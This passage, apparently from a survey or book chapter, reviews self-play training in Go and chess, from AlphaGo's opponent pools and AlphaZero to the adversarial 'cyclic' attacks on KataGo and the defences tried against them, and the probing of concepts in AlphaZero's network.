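AlphaGo started from a network that imitated strong human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. In each round, the current network played 128 games against an earlier version drawn at random from a pool. Training then made its moves from won games more likely and its moves from lost games less likely. The current network joined the pool every 500 rounds, so the pool held about 20 past versions after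 10,000 rounds. The researchers wrote that the pool was meant to stabilise training and stop the network from overfitting to its current self, which would mean learning tricks that work against only that opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest version switches from paper to scissors at once. If it trains against a pool of one rock and one paper, paper is still the best choice. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, paper averages 0.5 points a game and scissors averages 0. Scissors becomes the better choice only when paper makes up more than two-thirds of the pool. The pool therefore slows cycling, but it doesn't guarantee that the final network beats every earlier one, because training raises only the average score against the pool.

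After a day of training on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The paper doesn't compare training against the pool with training against only the latest version, so the pool's contribution to these results is unknown.

AlphaGo played better when its search explored moves suggested by the network trained to imitate human players than when it used the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Training against varied opponents had not made the stronger network's own play varied.

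### AlphaGo Zero's promotion match

In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself in each iteration, and a network in training learned from them. After every 1,000 training steps, the newer network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Silver and colleagues used this test to keep the training games at the best available quality, and they set the threshold above 50% to avoid replacing the best network with one that had won by luck.

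A network exactly as strong as the current best would pass such a test about once in 50 attempts, compared with nearly half the time if the threshold were 50%. The higher threshold also often rejects small improvements. A network that would win 53% of games in the long run passes only about one time in five, though it can keep training and be tested again 1,000 steps later.

The match protects against bad updates and bad luck, but not against cycles, because the challenger faces only one opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new agent learned to counter the previous one, it would win every game and pass, even though the agents were cycling through the same three moves. AlphaGo Zero's store of games may have given more protection against cycles. The network trained on positions from the latest 500,000 games, about 20 iterations' worth, so its training data still included situations from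 its recent past after its play had changed.

AlphaZero has no promotion match, which Zhang and colleagues call the only difference between its self-play procedure and AlphaGo Zero's. Silver and colleagues say little about why they removed it, except that AlphaZero updates its network continually instead of waiting for an iteration to finish. Saving games can't have been much of a reason, because the matches in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took about 280,000 games, compared with 4.9 million games of self-play. With continual updating, training games always reflect the agent's current play, so the network doesn't keep learning from a version it has already overtaken. However, a bad update can immediately make the training games worse.

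AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so it evidently didn't need the evaluation match. This doesn't show that removing the match helped, because AlphaZero also trained on twice as many positions per step.

### Variety from randomness

An agent that plays only its latest self needs a source of variety other than its opponents. Plaat attributes AlphaGo Zero's stable training to the very large number of games, the noise in its search, the random sampling of stored positions and the small size of each update. Plaat also points out that self-play has competing requirements, since positions should be varied within an iteration but progress from easy to hard over the whole of training. Self-play provides the progression automatically.

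A recent program relies on randomness even more. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained QZero without search. Its network estimates the value of every move, and a "temperature" setting determines how often the program plays moves other than the one it rates highest. The temperature falls during training, but the program draws its self-play setting from the whole range between the original and current values, so some games stay fairly random. Past versions serve only to measure progress. After five months on seven GPUs, QZero played at about AlphaGo's level.

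Liu and Wang describe the policy QZero learns as a Nash equilibrium. Beating past versions doesn't establish this, because an equilibrium agent must also hold its own against opponents trained specifically to beat it.

### Sixteen agents at once

Wu, Wei and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, returned to using several opponents, but these were agents learning at the same time rather than saved versions. Population-based training adjusts a program's settings while it learns. They used it to adjust the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and a weight x that multiplies the prediction error, (z − v)², in AlphaZero's loss. A larger x puts more emphasis on predicting results relative to copying the search's moves.

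Each iteration had four steps:

1. The program paired the 16 agents at random, and each pair played an eighth of the games. On a 9×9 board, that was 625 games per pair.
2. Every agent trained on all the games, including those it hadn't played in.
3. The agents played a round-robin tournament of 720 games, with six games between each pair.
4. The three weakest agents received the weights and settings of the three strongest. The program then multiplied the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.2.

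Training 16 networks takes less computation than one might expect, because most of the computation goes into generating games. The researchers cite ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero, which used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and only eight to train the network.

The tournament is a broader test than AlphaGo Zero's match. If three agents beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each would score 50% overall, so none would replace another. But after 90 games, an agent's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, twice that of a 400-game match, so luck must sometimes have decided which agents survived. The tournament also includes only current agents, and nothing prevents the whole population from forgetting how to beat its predecessors.

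On the 9×9 board, the researchers compared the population with eight baseline AlphaZero agents, trained separately with different settings. Each baseline generated a million games, as many as the entire population did, so together the baselines used almost eight times as much computation. The population's best agent won more than half its games against most of the baselines at most checkpoints. One exception was its score of 45.5% against the eighth baseline at iteration 175 of 200. In a second experiment, with networks that predicted results under several scoring handicaps, the population trailed the best baseline for much of the later part of training but finished ahead of all eight.

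For the full 19×19 board, Wu and colleagues first trained a single agent until it stopped improving, with a 47% win rate against ELF OpenGo. They then made a population of 16 copies with slightly different settings. The population's win rate was 71.2% after 30 iterations and 74.0% after 92, roughly 200 Elo points above the starting agent. Training the starting agent for another 100 iterations without the population brought no improvement.

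### A cycle among the baselines

Every five iterations, the eight 9×9 baselines also played one another, with 100 games per pair. Around iteration 160, each had a win rate below 50% against at least one of the others. If those results reflect true strength, there must be a cycle in which each agent tends to lose to the next. If you move from any agent to one that beats it, and keep doing so, you eventually return to an agent you have already visited, because every agent loses to some other and there are only eight.

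This is more direct evidence than human game records provide, because the agents had fixed weights and every pair played, but it isn't conclusive. If eight equally strong agents played 100 games per pair, luck alone would make every agent lose at least one match about nine times in ten. The baselines weren't equal throughout, since one beat each of the others in at least about 60% of games between iterations 100 and 150, but the leaders may have been nearly equal by iteration 160. Draws were also possible on this board, and if they counted as less than half a win, both sides of a close match could score below 50%. Longer matches between the agents in the suspected cycle would have shown whether it was real.

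### Better settings or better opponents?

The population could have helped by finding better settings or by giving each agent more varied opponents. Wu and colleagues expected both benefits and suggested that different agents might find one another's weaknesses more easily than a single agent finds its own.

Good evidence supports the settings on 9×9. The average learning rate rose from 0.02 to 0.03, then fell to about 0.003 by iteration 100, much like hand-designed schedules. The average x rose from 1 to 7.5 and later settled between 2 and 4. The two strongest baselines had x = 2, the highest value the researchers had tried by hand.

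Two further runs kept the 16 agents and their random pairings but stopped altering the settings. One still replaced weak agents with strong ones, and all its agents had the same x after 15 iterations. The other replaced no agents, so the original variety of settings remained. Both versions lost to the full method, so having 16 opponents was not enough to match it. The version without replacement did slightly worse than the other. The researchers suspect that weak agents held the others back, since all the agents had to learn from their games.

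The settings explain less of the improvement on 19×19. The average learning rate started at 0.0001 and fell to 0.00005, the value at which the single agent had stopped improving. The loss weight rose from 0.2 to about 0.3, then returned to 0.2. These temporary changes may have been enough to restart the network's improvement, or the varied opponents may have mattered more here. But all 16 agents began with identical weights, so their opponents hardly varied at first.

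The study lacks a control experiment in which 16 agents adjust their settings in the same way, share their games, and have the best agent picked at the end, but each agent plays only itself. Sharing games and picking the best of 16 agents could each raise the results without any benefit from varied opponents. The study therefore shows that the combined method worked better than ordinary AlphaZero training, but not that playing against a population was the reason.

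### Choosing where games start

A program can also get new objectives by practising from new positions against the same opponent. AlphaGo's developers used an early form of this to train the network that predicts results. When they trained it on complete human games, the network memorised the games, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone but share the same result. So they generated 30 million separate games and used one position from each. In each game, the network that imitated human players played a random number of opening moves, the program added one random legal move, and the stronger network finished the game. The average squared error on unseen positions was 0.234, against 0.37 after training on human games, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

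Later programs went back to starting at the beginning. AlphaGo Zero chose moves in proportion to the search's visits only for the first 30 moves, then always played the most visited one, so late positions varied less. Trudeau and Bowling identify this as a weakness of such programs. They tested Go-Exploit, their method of restarting games from stored positions, with archives of positions from played games and of positions that the search had merely considered. These are the win rates against AlphaZero on 9×9 after equal amounts of training data:

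| Positions in the archive | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All played | 79.0% | 64.1% |
| Recently played | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Random sample of searched | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Recently searched | 75.3% | 65.2% |

Each method had 30 training runs, so a few lucky runs are unlikely to explain these differences from AlphaZero. Having an archive mattered much more than which archive was used.

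Part of the benefit comes from shorter games. Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games as AlphaZero for the same number of positions, so it had more independent results to learn from. It also predicted results more accurately in games played from the beginning, even though AlphaZero had trained only on such games.

KataGo's self-play already varied its starting positions by sampling the first few moves from the network's probabilities and sometimes branching off with a different move. Trudeau and Bowling found that this helped AlphaZero less than Go-Exploit did, but they made the comparison only in Connect Four.

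Go-Exploit's lead shrank as training went on. Tsai and colleagues saw the same thing in their own tests. They think a strong agent has already mastered most of the positions in the archive, so choosing among them at random wastes much of its practice. Their method starts half its games from a small store of high-regret positions, which the agent has misjudged. The chance of picking a position is proportional to its regret to the tenth power, so one with a regret of 0.8 is about 1,000 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.4.

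The method also considers positions that appeared only in the search. These have no final result from which to calculate regret, so an extra output of the network learns to rank them by regret. Ranking worked better than predicting the exact regret because most positions have almost no regret, and the high values change as soon as the agent practises those positions.

On 9×9 Go, with two training runs per method, the regret method was rated 76 Elo above AlphaZero and 96 above Go-Exploit. It also had the highest win rate against KataGo, at 53.6%, compared with 49.5% for Go-Exploit and 45.5% for AlphaZero. Go-Exploit therefore ranked below AlphaZero by Elo but above it against KataGo. The Elo ratings came from games against a single earlier AlphaZero network, so the order of these two methods may depend on the opponent.

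The average regret of stored 9×9 positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left. Some of that fall would happen without any learning, because a position can enter after one unusually surprising game, and the next game from it will probably be less surprising.

In all these methods, the same network still plays both sides. If it misjudges a position and also misses the move that would punish the mistake, the game's result matches its evaluation and the regret stays low. Restarting from that position won't reveal the error unless one side happens to find the right move. An opponent trained to look for such errors might find this one, or people can supply suitable positions, as KataGo's developers later did.

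## Adversarial tests: weaknesses that self-play leaves behind

Researchers can look for errors that self-play leaves uncorrected by training one agent, the *adversary*, solely to beat another, the *victim*. The victim's weights stay fixed, so the adversary can specialise in the victim's mistakes and needn't play well against other agents.

An adversary only approximates the best response to its victim, and a better adversary might gain more, so its results give a lower limit on the victim's exploitability. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, an adversary that wins 65% of its games averages 0.30 points, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.30.

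*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of this kind by Timbers and colleagues (2022), who attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits a move, so the replica's exploitability was at least 0.80 and 0.30 respectively. Wang and colleagues think the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional, but they aren't sure it was superhuman. They themselves attacked KataGo, whose strength was not in doubt.

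### Training against a frozen KataGo

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" tested the strongest KataGo network available in 2022, which had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train. Even without search, the network played about as well as a top-100 European player. The paper estimates that with 4,096 search visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

The adversary learned through a modified AlphaZero loop. It played its training games against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. For this, the attackers could query the network on any position, but they had no access to its weights.

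This search models the victim as playing directly from its network, without looking ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Against victims with up to 128 visits, the final adversary did no better with the more accurate version.

The adversary started with random weights and would have learned almost nothing by losing every game to a strong KataGo, so the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version from the project's archive. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search. KataGo's network design also helped, because it has an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. The adversary could learn from this prediction even when it lost.

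### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. The adversary had trained for only 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, a player scores for stones on the board and for empty areas that border only that player's stones. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. Two people would normally agree that these stray stones were as good as captured and remove them before counting. The computer rules have no such step, so the large empty areas around the stray stones counted for neither player. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won because its corner still counted.

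KataGo had trained under these rules and the researchers had set it to use them, so the result was more than a technicality. The trick had clear limits. Against KataGo with just 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with its lower-compute search and 88% with the accurate one. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

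### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against KataGo with the passing rule in place, and the new adversary found a different weakness.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to them are the group's liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures all of it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

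In this attack, the adversary forms a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, and an ordinary club player would take one of them, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary captures so many stones that KataGo loses the game.

This *cyclic* adversary (named after the ring of stones, not after cycles among agents) won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 95.7% of games with the passing rule and 97.3% of 1,000 games without it, so the rule did not create the weakness. The adversary trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training.

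More search helped KataGo, but slowly. In 50 games at each setting, the adversary won 82% when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million. With so few games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help.

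KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.95 points a game (out of a possible 1) with 4,096 visits and about 0.44 with ten million.

KataGo badly misjudged these positions. In a typical loss, it put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly switched to predicting a loss, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes victims that still predicted a win with high confidence many moves after they could no longer save the game.

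Search helped so little partly because it averages the network's own evaluations. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, thousands of visits won't correct the error unless the search looks far enough ahead to reach positions where the ring is clearly lost. The search also tends to spend few visits on the adversary's winning moves if the network rates them all as bad.

The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few units in the 26th responded very differently. Later training against cyclic attacks changed the same units, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake.

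KataGo also had different weaknesses at different stages of training. An attack that worked against an early version did poorly against later ones, and the final attack did poorly against that early version. Self-play had removed some weaknesses, but others remained or appeared.

### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, but they are surprising for an agent that loses to beginners.

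A person could use the attack against other programs much more successfully than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt with cyclic attacks.

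The adversary had therefore found a general method, not just a sequence of moves that happened to work against one network. People had played against KataGo and studied with it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had found the weakness.

### A cycle with a superhuman agent in it

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle distinguishes the attack from ordinary progress, because an adversary that had become a better Go player than KataGo would beat amateurs too. Elo ratings calculated only from the adversary's games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it about 620 points ahead of KataGo, which would make it by far the strongest Go player in the world.

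Wang and colleagues contrast this result with the spinning top hypothesis, which they take to imply that results among very capable agents should be mostly transitive. The cycle does contradict the idealised form of the hypothesis, because agents in a cycle have to share a layer, and this layer would stretch from amateurs to a program far stronger than any professional. Nash clustering also groups the three agents together if there are no others. Each wins almost every game against the next, so each gets about a third of the equilibrium weight, and the amateur is in the top cluster with KataGo.

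But that grouping depends on which other agents are in the table. Later versions of KataGo learned to beat this adversary, and they would surely beat the old KataGo and the amateur too. If one of them were added, it would be alone in the top cluster, at least until someone trained a new adversary against it. Under the hypothesis, cycles become rarer as agents approach perfect play. KataGo's lead over humans doesn't show how close it is to perfect play, and the wide part of the spinning top could extend well above human level.

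Pelrine's results suggest a cycle in which all three players are good at Go, unlike the adversary, which might be dismissed because it is hopeless at ordinary Go. Pelrine beats KataGo with the attack, KataGo beats top professionals, and a top professional would presumably beat Pelrine in a normal game. The cycle would disappear if the professional also learned the attack, so it depends on what each player knows.

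Something similar happens among programs. According to the release notes for a special 9×9 KataGo network, results between top bots on that board size are often non-transitive, because each bot happens to play the best moves in some openings and not in others.

The hypothesis could therefore still be right about the overall shape of Go, but it doesn't justify assuming that a strong enough program is no longer part of any cycle. Self-play made KataGo superhuman without making it hard to beat. This cycle is also better evidence about real agents than Czarnecki and colleagues' theorem, which relied on players who lose on purpose. KataGo and the amateurs were trying to win, and a standard training method produced the agent that completed the cycle.

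### Teaching KataGo the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This is the same idea as training AlphaZero on Penrose positions.

The original adversary gradually stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

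Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up with a broader study of defences. They expected Go to be one of the easier domains in which to build a system without such weaknesses, because the programs are far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can learn to stop the cyclic attack from a short explanation. They wanted a defended agent to avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, take a lot of computation to attack, and be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

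They tested KataGo's own training on seeded positions, a longer contest between attacker and defender, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three:

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023** | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
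| **Victim after nine rounds** | Final adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Victim after nine rounds** | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| **Victim after nine rounds** | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| **Vision transformer** | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions more than twice as much as the May network had. Online players kept finding new kinds of ring, and as Wu added them, the share of seeded games grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary never beat the December network. After further training, which used 8% as much computation as the defence, it won up to 92% of games, though fewer when the victim searched more. In February 2024 Wu also added positions from the latest attacks, but another retrained adversary beat the next network by making KataGo build a bigger, more oblong ring.

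The gift attack exploits Go's ban on recreating an earlier board position, rather than a weakness involving rings. Without the ban, some games could go on forever. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones where KataGo could normally capture one back. The adversary has arranged the board so that the ban makes this recapture illegal. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead comes back to life. KataGo would have gained nothing from the exchange even if the recapture had been legal.

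KataGo's network receives a list of moves that the repetition rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. But when its developer changed the version of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The rule hardly ever affects the result of a game, and similar shapes come up in normal play without causing harm, so self-play probably gave the network very few examples of the exception. The mistake takes only two or three moves, so a deeper search avoids it more easily than it avoids the loss of a ring.

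### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Supplying positions by hand depends on people knowing what to include. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the process. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then alternated between two steps:

1. The victim trained until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
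2. The adversary trained against the new victim until it won most games at a chosen level of search, or until it had used up its computing budget.

They repeated this nine times. With 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. Adversaries could also beat the earlier victims.

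Both sides kept improving without forgetting what they had learned, unlike agents in rock-paper-scissors self-play. The victim's store of training games was large enough to include examples from every round. The main problem was that the victim had trained against too few kinds of attack. Keeping old opponents wouldn't have solved this, because the victim could already beat them. The final adversary beat it in 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

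That adversary's total training took 26% as much computation as the final victim's, including the victim's original self-play. But within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited how many attacks the victim could train against.

All nine new adversaries used a ring, varying its size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to stop, but the victims did not, because what they learned from one variant transferred poorly to the next.

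One reason for the lack of variety is that each adversary started with its predecessor's weights. It could already capture rings, so the quickest way to start winning again was to change the ring slightly. The training also rewarded only wins, so an adversary that had found one successful ring got no extra reward for finding another. AZ_db, by contrast, rewards a player for playing differently from a teammate.

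Rings also vary widely. A ring can be large or small, with a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be in a capturing race with a group outside it. The number of liberties matters for every group involved. Six such features with three possibilities each would already give 729 combinations. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but they come up constantly in self-play, so networks train on many of them.

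To test the final victim against a less closely related attacker, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version that didn't yet use rings. It also learned a cyclic attack, with a long, thin ring and many stones that were one move from capture. After training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. The gift adversary had started from the same early version and found a new kind of attack against a different victim. A different starting point can lead to a different kind of attack, but it doesn't guarantee one.

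A method that explicitly looks for variety might do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes one for a football video game. It divides the pitch into a grid and keeps the most damaging situation for each position of the ball, so the search can't settle on a single weakness. A similar method for Go might keep the best attack for each type of ring. Someone would have to define those types, though, and they wouldn't include the gift attack.

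### The network or the training?

All the programs known to lose to cyclic attacks used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. To judge a large group, such a network has to pass information along the stones step by step. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's developer suspected that this caused the losses. The network may have learned a local way of deciding whether a group is alive, which fails for larger groups. A ring might cause particular trouble, because information that travels round it returns to where it started.

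To test this, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned from its own games for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 search visits per move, it played at an estimated top-human level and won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer still lost rings of stones. A retrained adversary beat it in most games, and even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where they can't be very large. Since the transformer shares this weakness, convolutional networks can't be its only cause.

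Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the main cause. An agent that always plays an opponent with the same strength and way of evaluating positions may have little reason to explore. If the network's evaluation misses that a ring is vulnerable, neither side tries to capture one, and the network never trains on the losses that would correct the error. This fits the success of seeded positions against known attacks, because those positions supply the missing experience.

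The evidence that self-play causes these weaknesses still comes largely from ruling out other causes. The programs share other features, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning in general, or that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem. A direct test would train two similar networks, one by self-play and one against a varied population, then attack each with the same amount of computation.

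The type of network seems to affect how serious the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced the error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07, and an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. This improvement may not hold against a retrained adversary, since KataGo's networks reduced the original adversary's win rate almost to zero and then lost to a retrained one.

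### What the defences achieved

All of the defended programs still made blunders that a human would avoid, and human experts could carry out several of the new attacks themselves. The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. Wang and colleagues found that raising the adversary's win rate took more computation against the seeded KataGo than against the original. They think that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical.

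The clearest gain was that search helped the victim more. The attack on the undefended KataGo still worked at ten million visits, while the win rate of the separately trained attack on the nine-round victim fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096 and then levelled off. Another adversary, which started from the fully trained cyclic attacker, also failed when this victim searched more. But the final adversary of the nine rounds did much better against the same victim, so the two failures didn't prove it was safe. Any such test gives only a lower limit on exploitability, and a defence can look strong because the attacker got stuck in training. Tseng and colleagues think this happened in several of their own rounds, where the adversary did poorly but the victim was probably no more secure than the final one.

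The tests also favour the attacker by keeping the victim's weights fixed. A person who loses a ring of stones once will probably watch for it afterwards, but a frozen network keeps making the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This might protect a program that runs on its owner's server, but it wouldn't protect a downloaded copy of KataGo.

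Training with a population is another plausible remedy. Wang and colleagues list several such methods, including PSRO, AlphaStar's league and the population-based training in Czempin and Gleave's *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), which may be more robust than self-play but require more computation. Li and colleagues' results in xiangqi also suggest that training with a population improves robustness, but their attackers were weak. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a population to test whether it resisted attack.

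The nine rounds suggest that the choice of population would matter. If every member came from ordinary self-play, they might all share the same blind spot, and playing one another wouldn't train them to protect a ring. The programs that lost to cyclic attacks came from several separate projects, so training agents independently doesn't seem to be enough. A useful population would probably need some members that train specifically to exploit the others, with an incentive to find different weaknesses.

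Both groups also mention methods designed to find an equilibrium directly. One of these, DeepNash, learned to play Stratego, a game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as Go's. Its success suggests that Go's size needn't rule out such methods, but it is little evidence of whether they could match KataGo's ordinary playing strength.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training run began in November 2020 and is still going. By mid-2026, volunteers had contributed 95.3 million training games and the run had produced or adopted 944 networks, according to the KataGo training site. The site rates the networks in games against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only one another. These matches can reveal cycles among the project's networks, but not a weakness that all of them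 share.

People still supply some of the training positions. The special 9×9 network trained on games that began from a wide range of positions, including blind spots that people had identified by hand, openings from human games, and positions from matches in which one version of KataGo had beaten another. In tests with varied openings, it was sometimes as much as 200 Elo stronger on 9×9 than the main networks. According to its release notes, it probably has different blind spots of its own.

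The biggest recent change to KataGo is its move to transformer networks. In September 2026, the project reported that training with the new models was fast and healthy. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis based on KataGo, says the new design misreads complicated fights less often, but that claim is about ordinary games. The attacks by Wang and Tseng and their colleagues predate these networks, and their experiment with a transformer gives no reason to assume that the change has fixed the weaknesses they found.

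In 2026, Shin Jin-seo, a leading South Korean professional, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, apparently without using a cyclic attack. The result suggests that the gap between the best human and the best program may be smaller than many people had assumed, even when nobody exploits a known weakness. It doesn't show that Shin is stronger than KataGo in an even game, because two stones are a substantial advantage at this level.

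## Studies of new ideas: what the systems found and what people learned

After training by self-play, KataGo still made blunders that amateurs could exploit, but programs trained this way have also found strong moves that experts had overlooked. These discoveries are harder to assess than an adversary, which can be judged by its win rate. A surprising move isn't necessarily a good one, and people who play better after seeing it may have copied it without understanding the idea.

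### Move 37

The best-known example comes from the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. On move 37, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players usually do this on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth, which according to conventional teaching gives the opponent too much territory underneath. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reported that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the year before, says in a Google Arts & Culture exhibition that no experienced human would have played move 37.

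AlphaGo's model of human play gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose the move, a figure that *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* repeats. This measures how unusual the move was, not how good. About 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, and a strong player would never consider most of them, usually for good reason. People can find improbable moves too. In a statement reproduced by History of Information, DeepMind gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won.

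AlphaGo's victory in the second game doesn't show how much move 37 contributed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed the game with KataGo and found that AlphaGo's winning chances rose most at move 50. The strange moves people remember are also a biased sample, because people forget those that come before a loss. A fairer test would pick surprising moves by a fixed rule, from both won and lost games, and have a stronger program compare each with the alternatives.

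### Reading concepts from the network

Another approach is to examine the network's internal representations. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so any human chess concepts its network represents must have come from self-play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts at many points during a million-step training run.

AlphaZero's chess network processes a position in 20 successive layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* tries to calculate a concept from them by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results:

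estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. The concept might be whether a player can capture the enemy queen, or the score that Stockfish gives the position. The researchers used ordinary code to calculate the concept's true value for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They chose the weights that best reproduced these values, then tested the probe on other positions. They penalised large weights, which pushed most of them to zero and kept the probe simple. They did not change AlphaZero's own weights.

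For concepts with a range of values, the measure of accuracy is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

If the true values in three positions are −1, 0 and 1, and the probe's estimates are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared differences between the true values and their average add up to 2. This gives an r² of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

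The r² for Stockfish's overall score was very low early in training but passed 0.75 in the tenth layer by 64,000 steps. Many other concepts became easier to read from the network starting at about 32,000 steps. The researchers also tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter at about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by AlphaZero's evaluations were close to those in chess textbooks.

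Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, compared games between versions from different stages without seeing these measurements. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety, which fits the order the probes suggested.

### What a probe can't show

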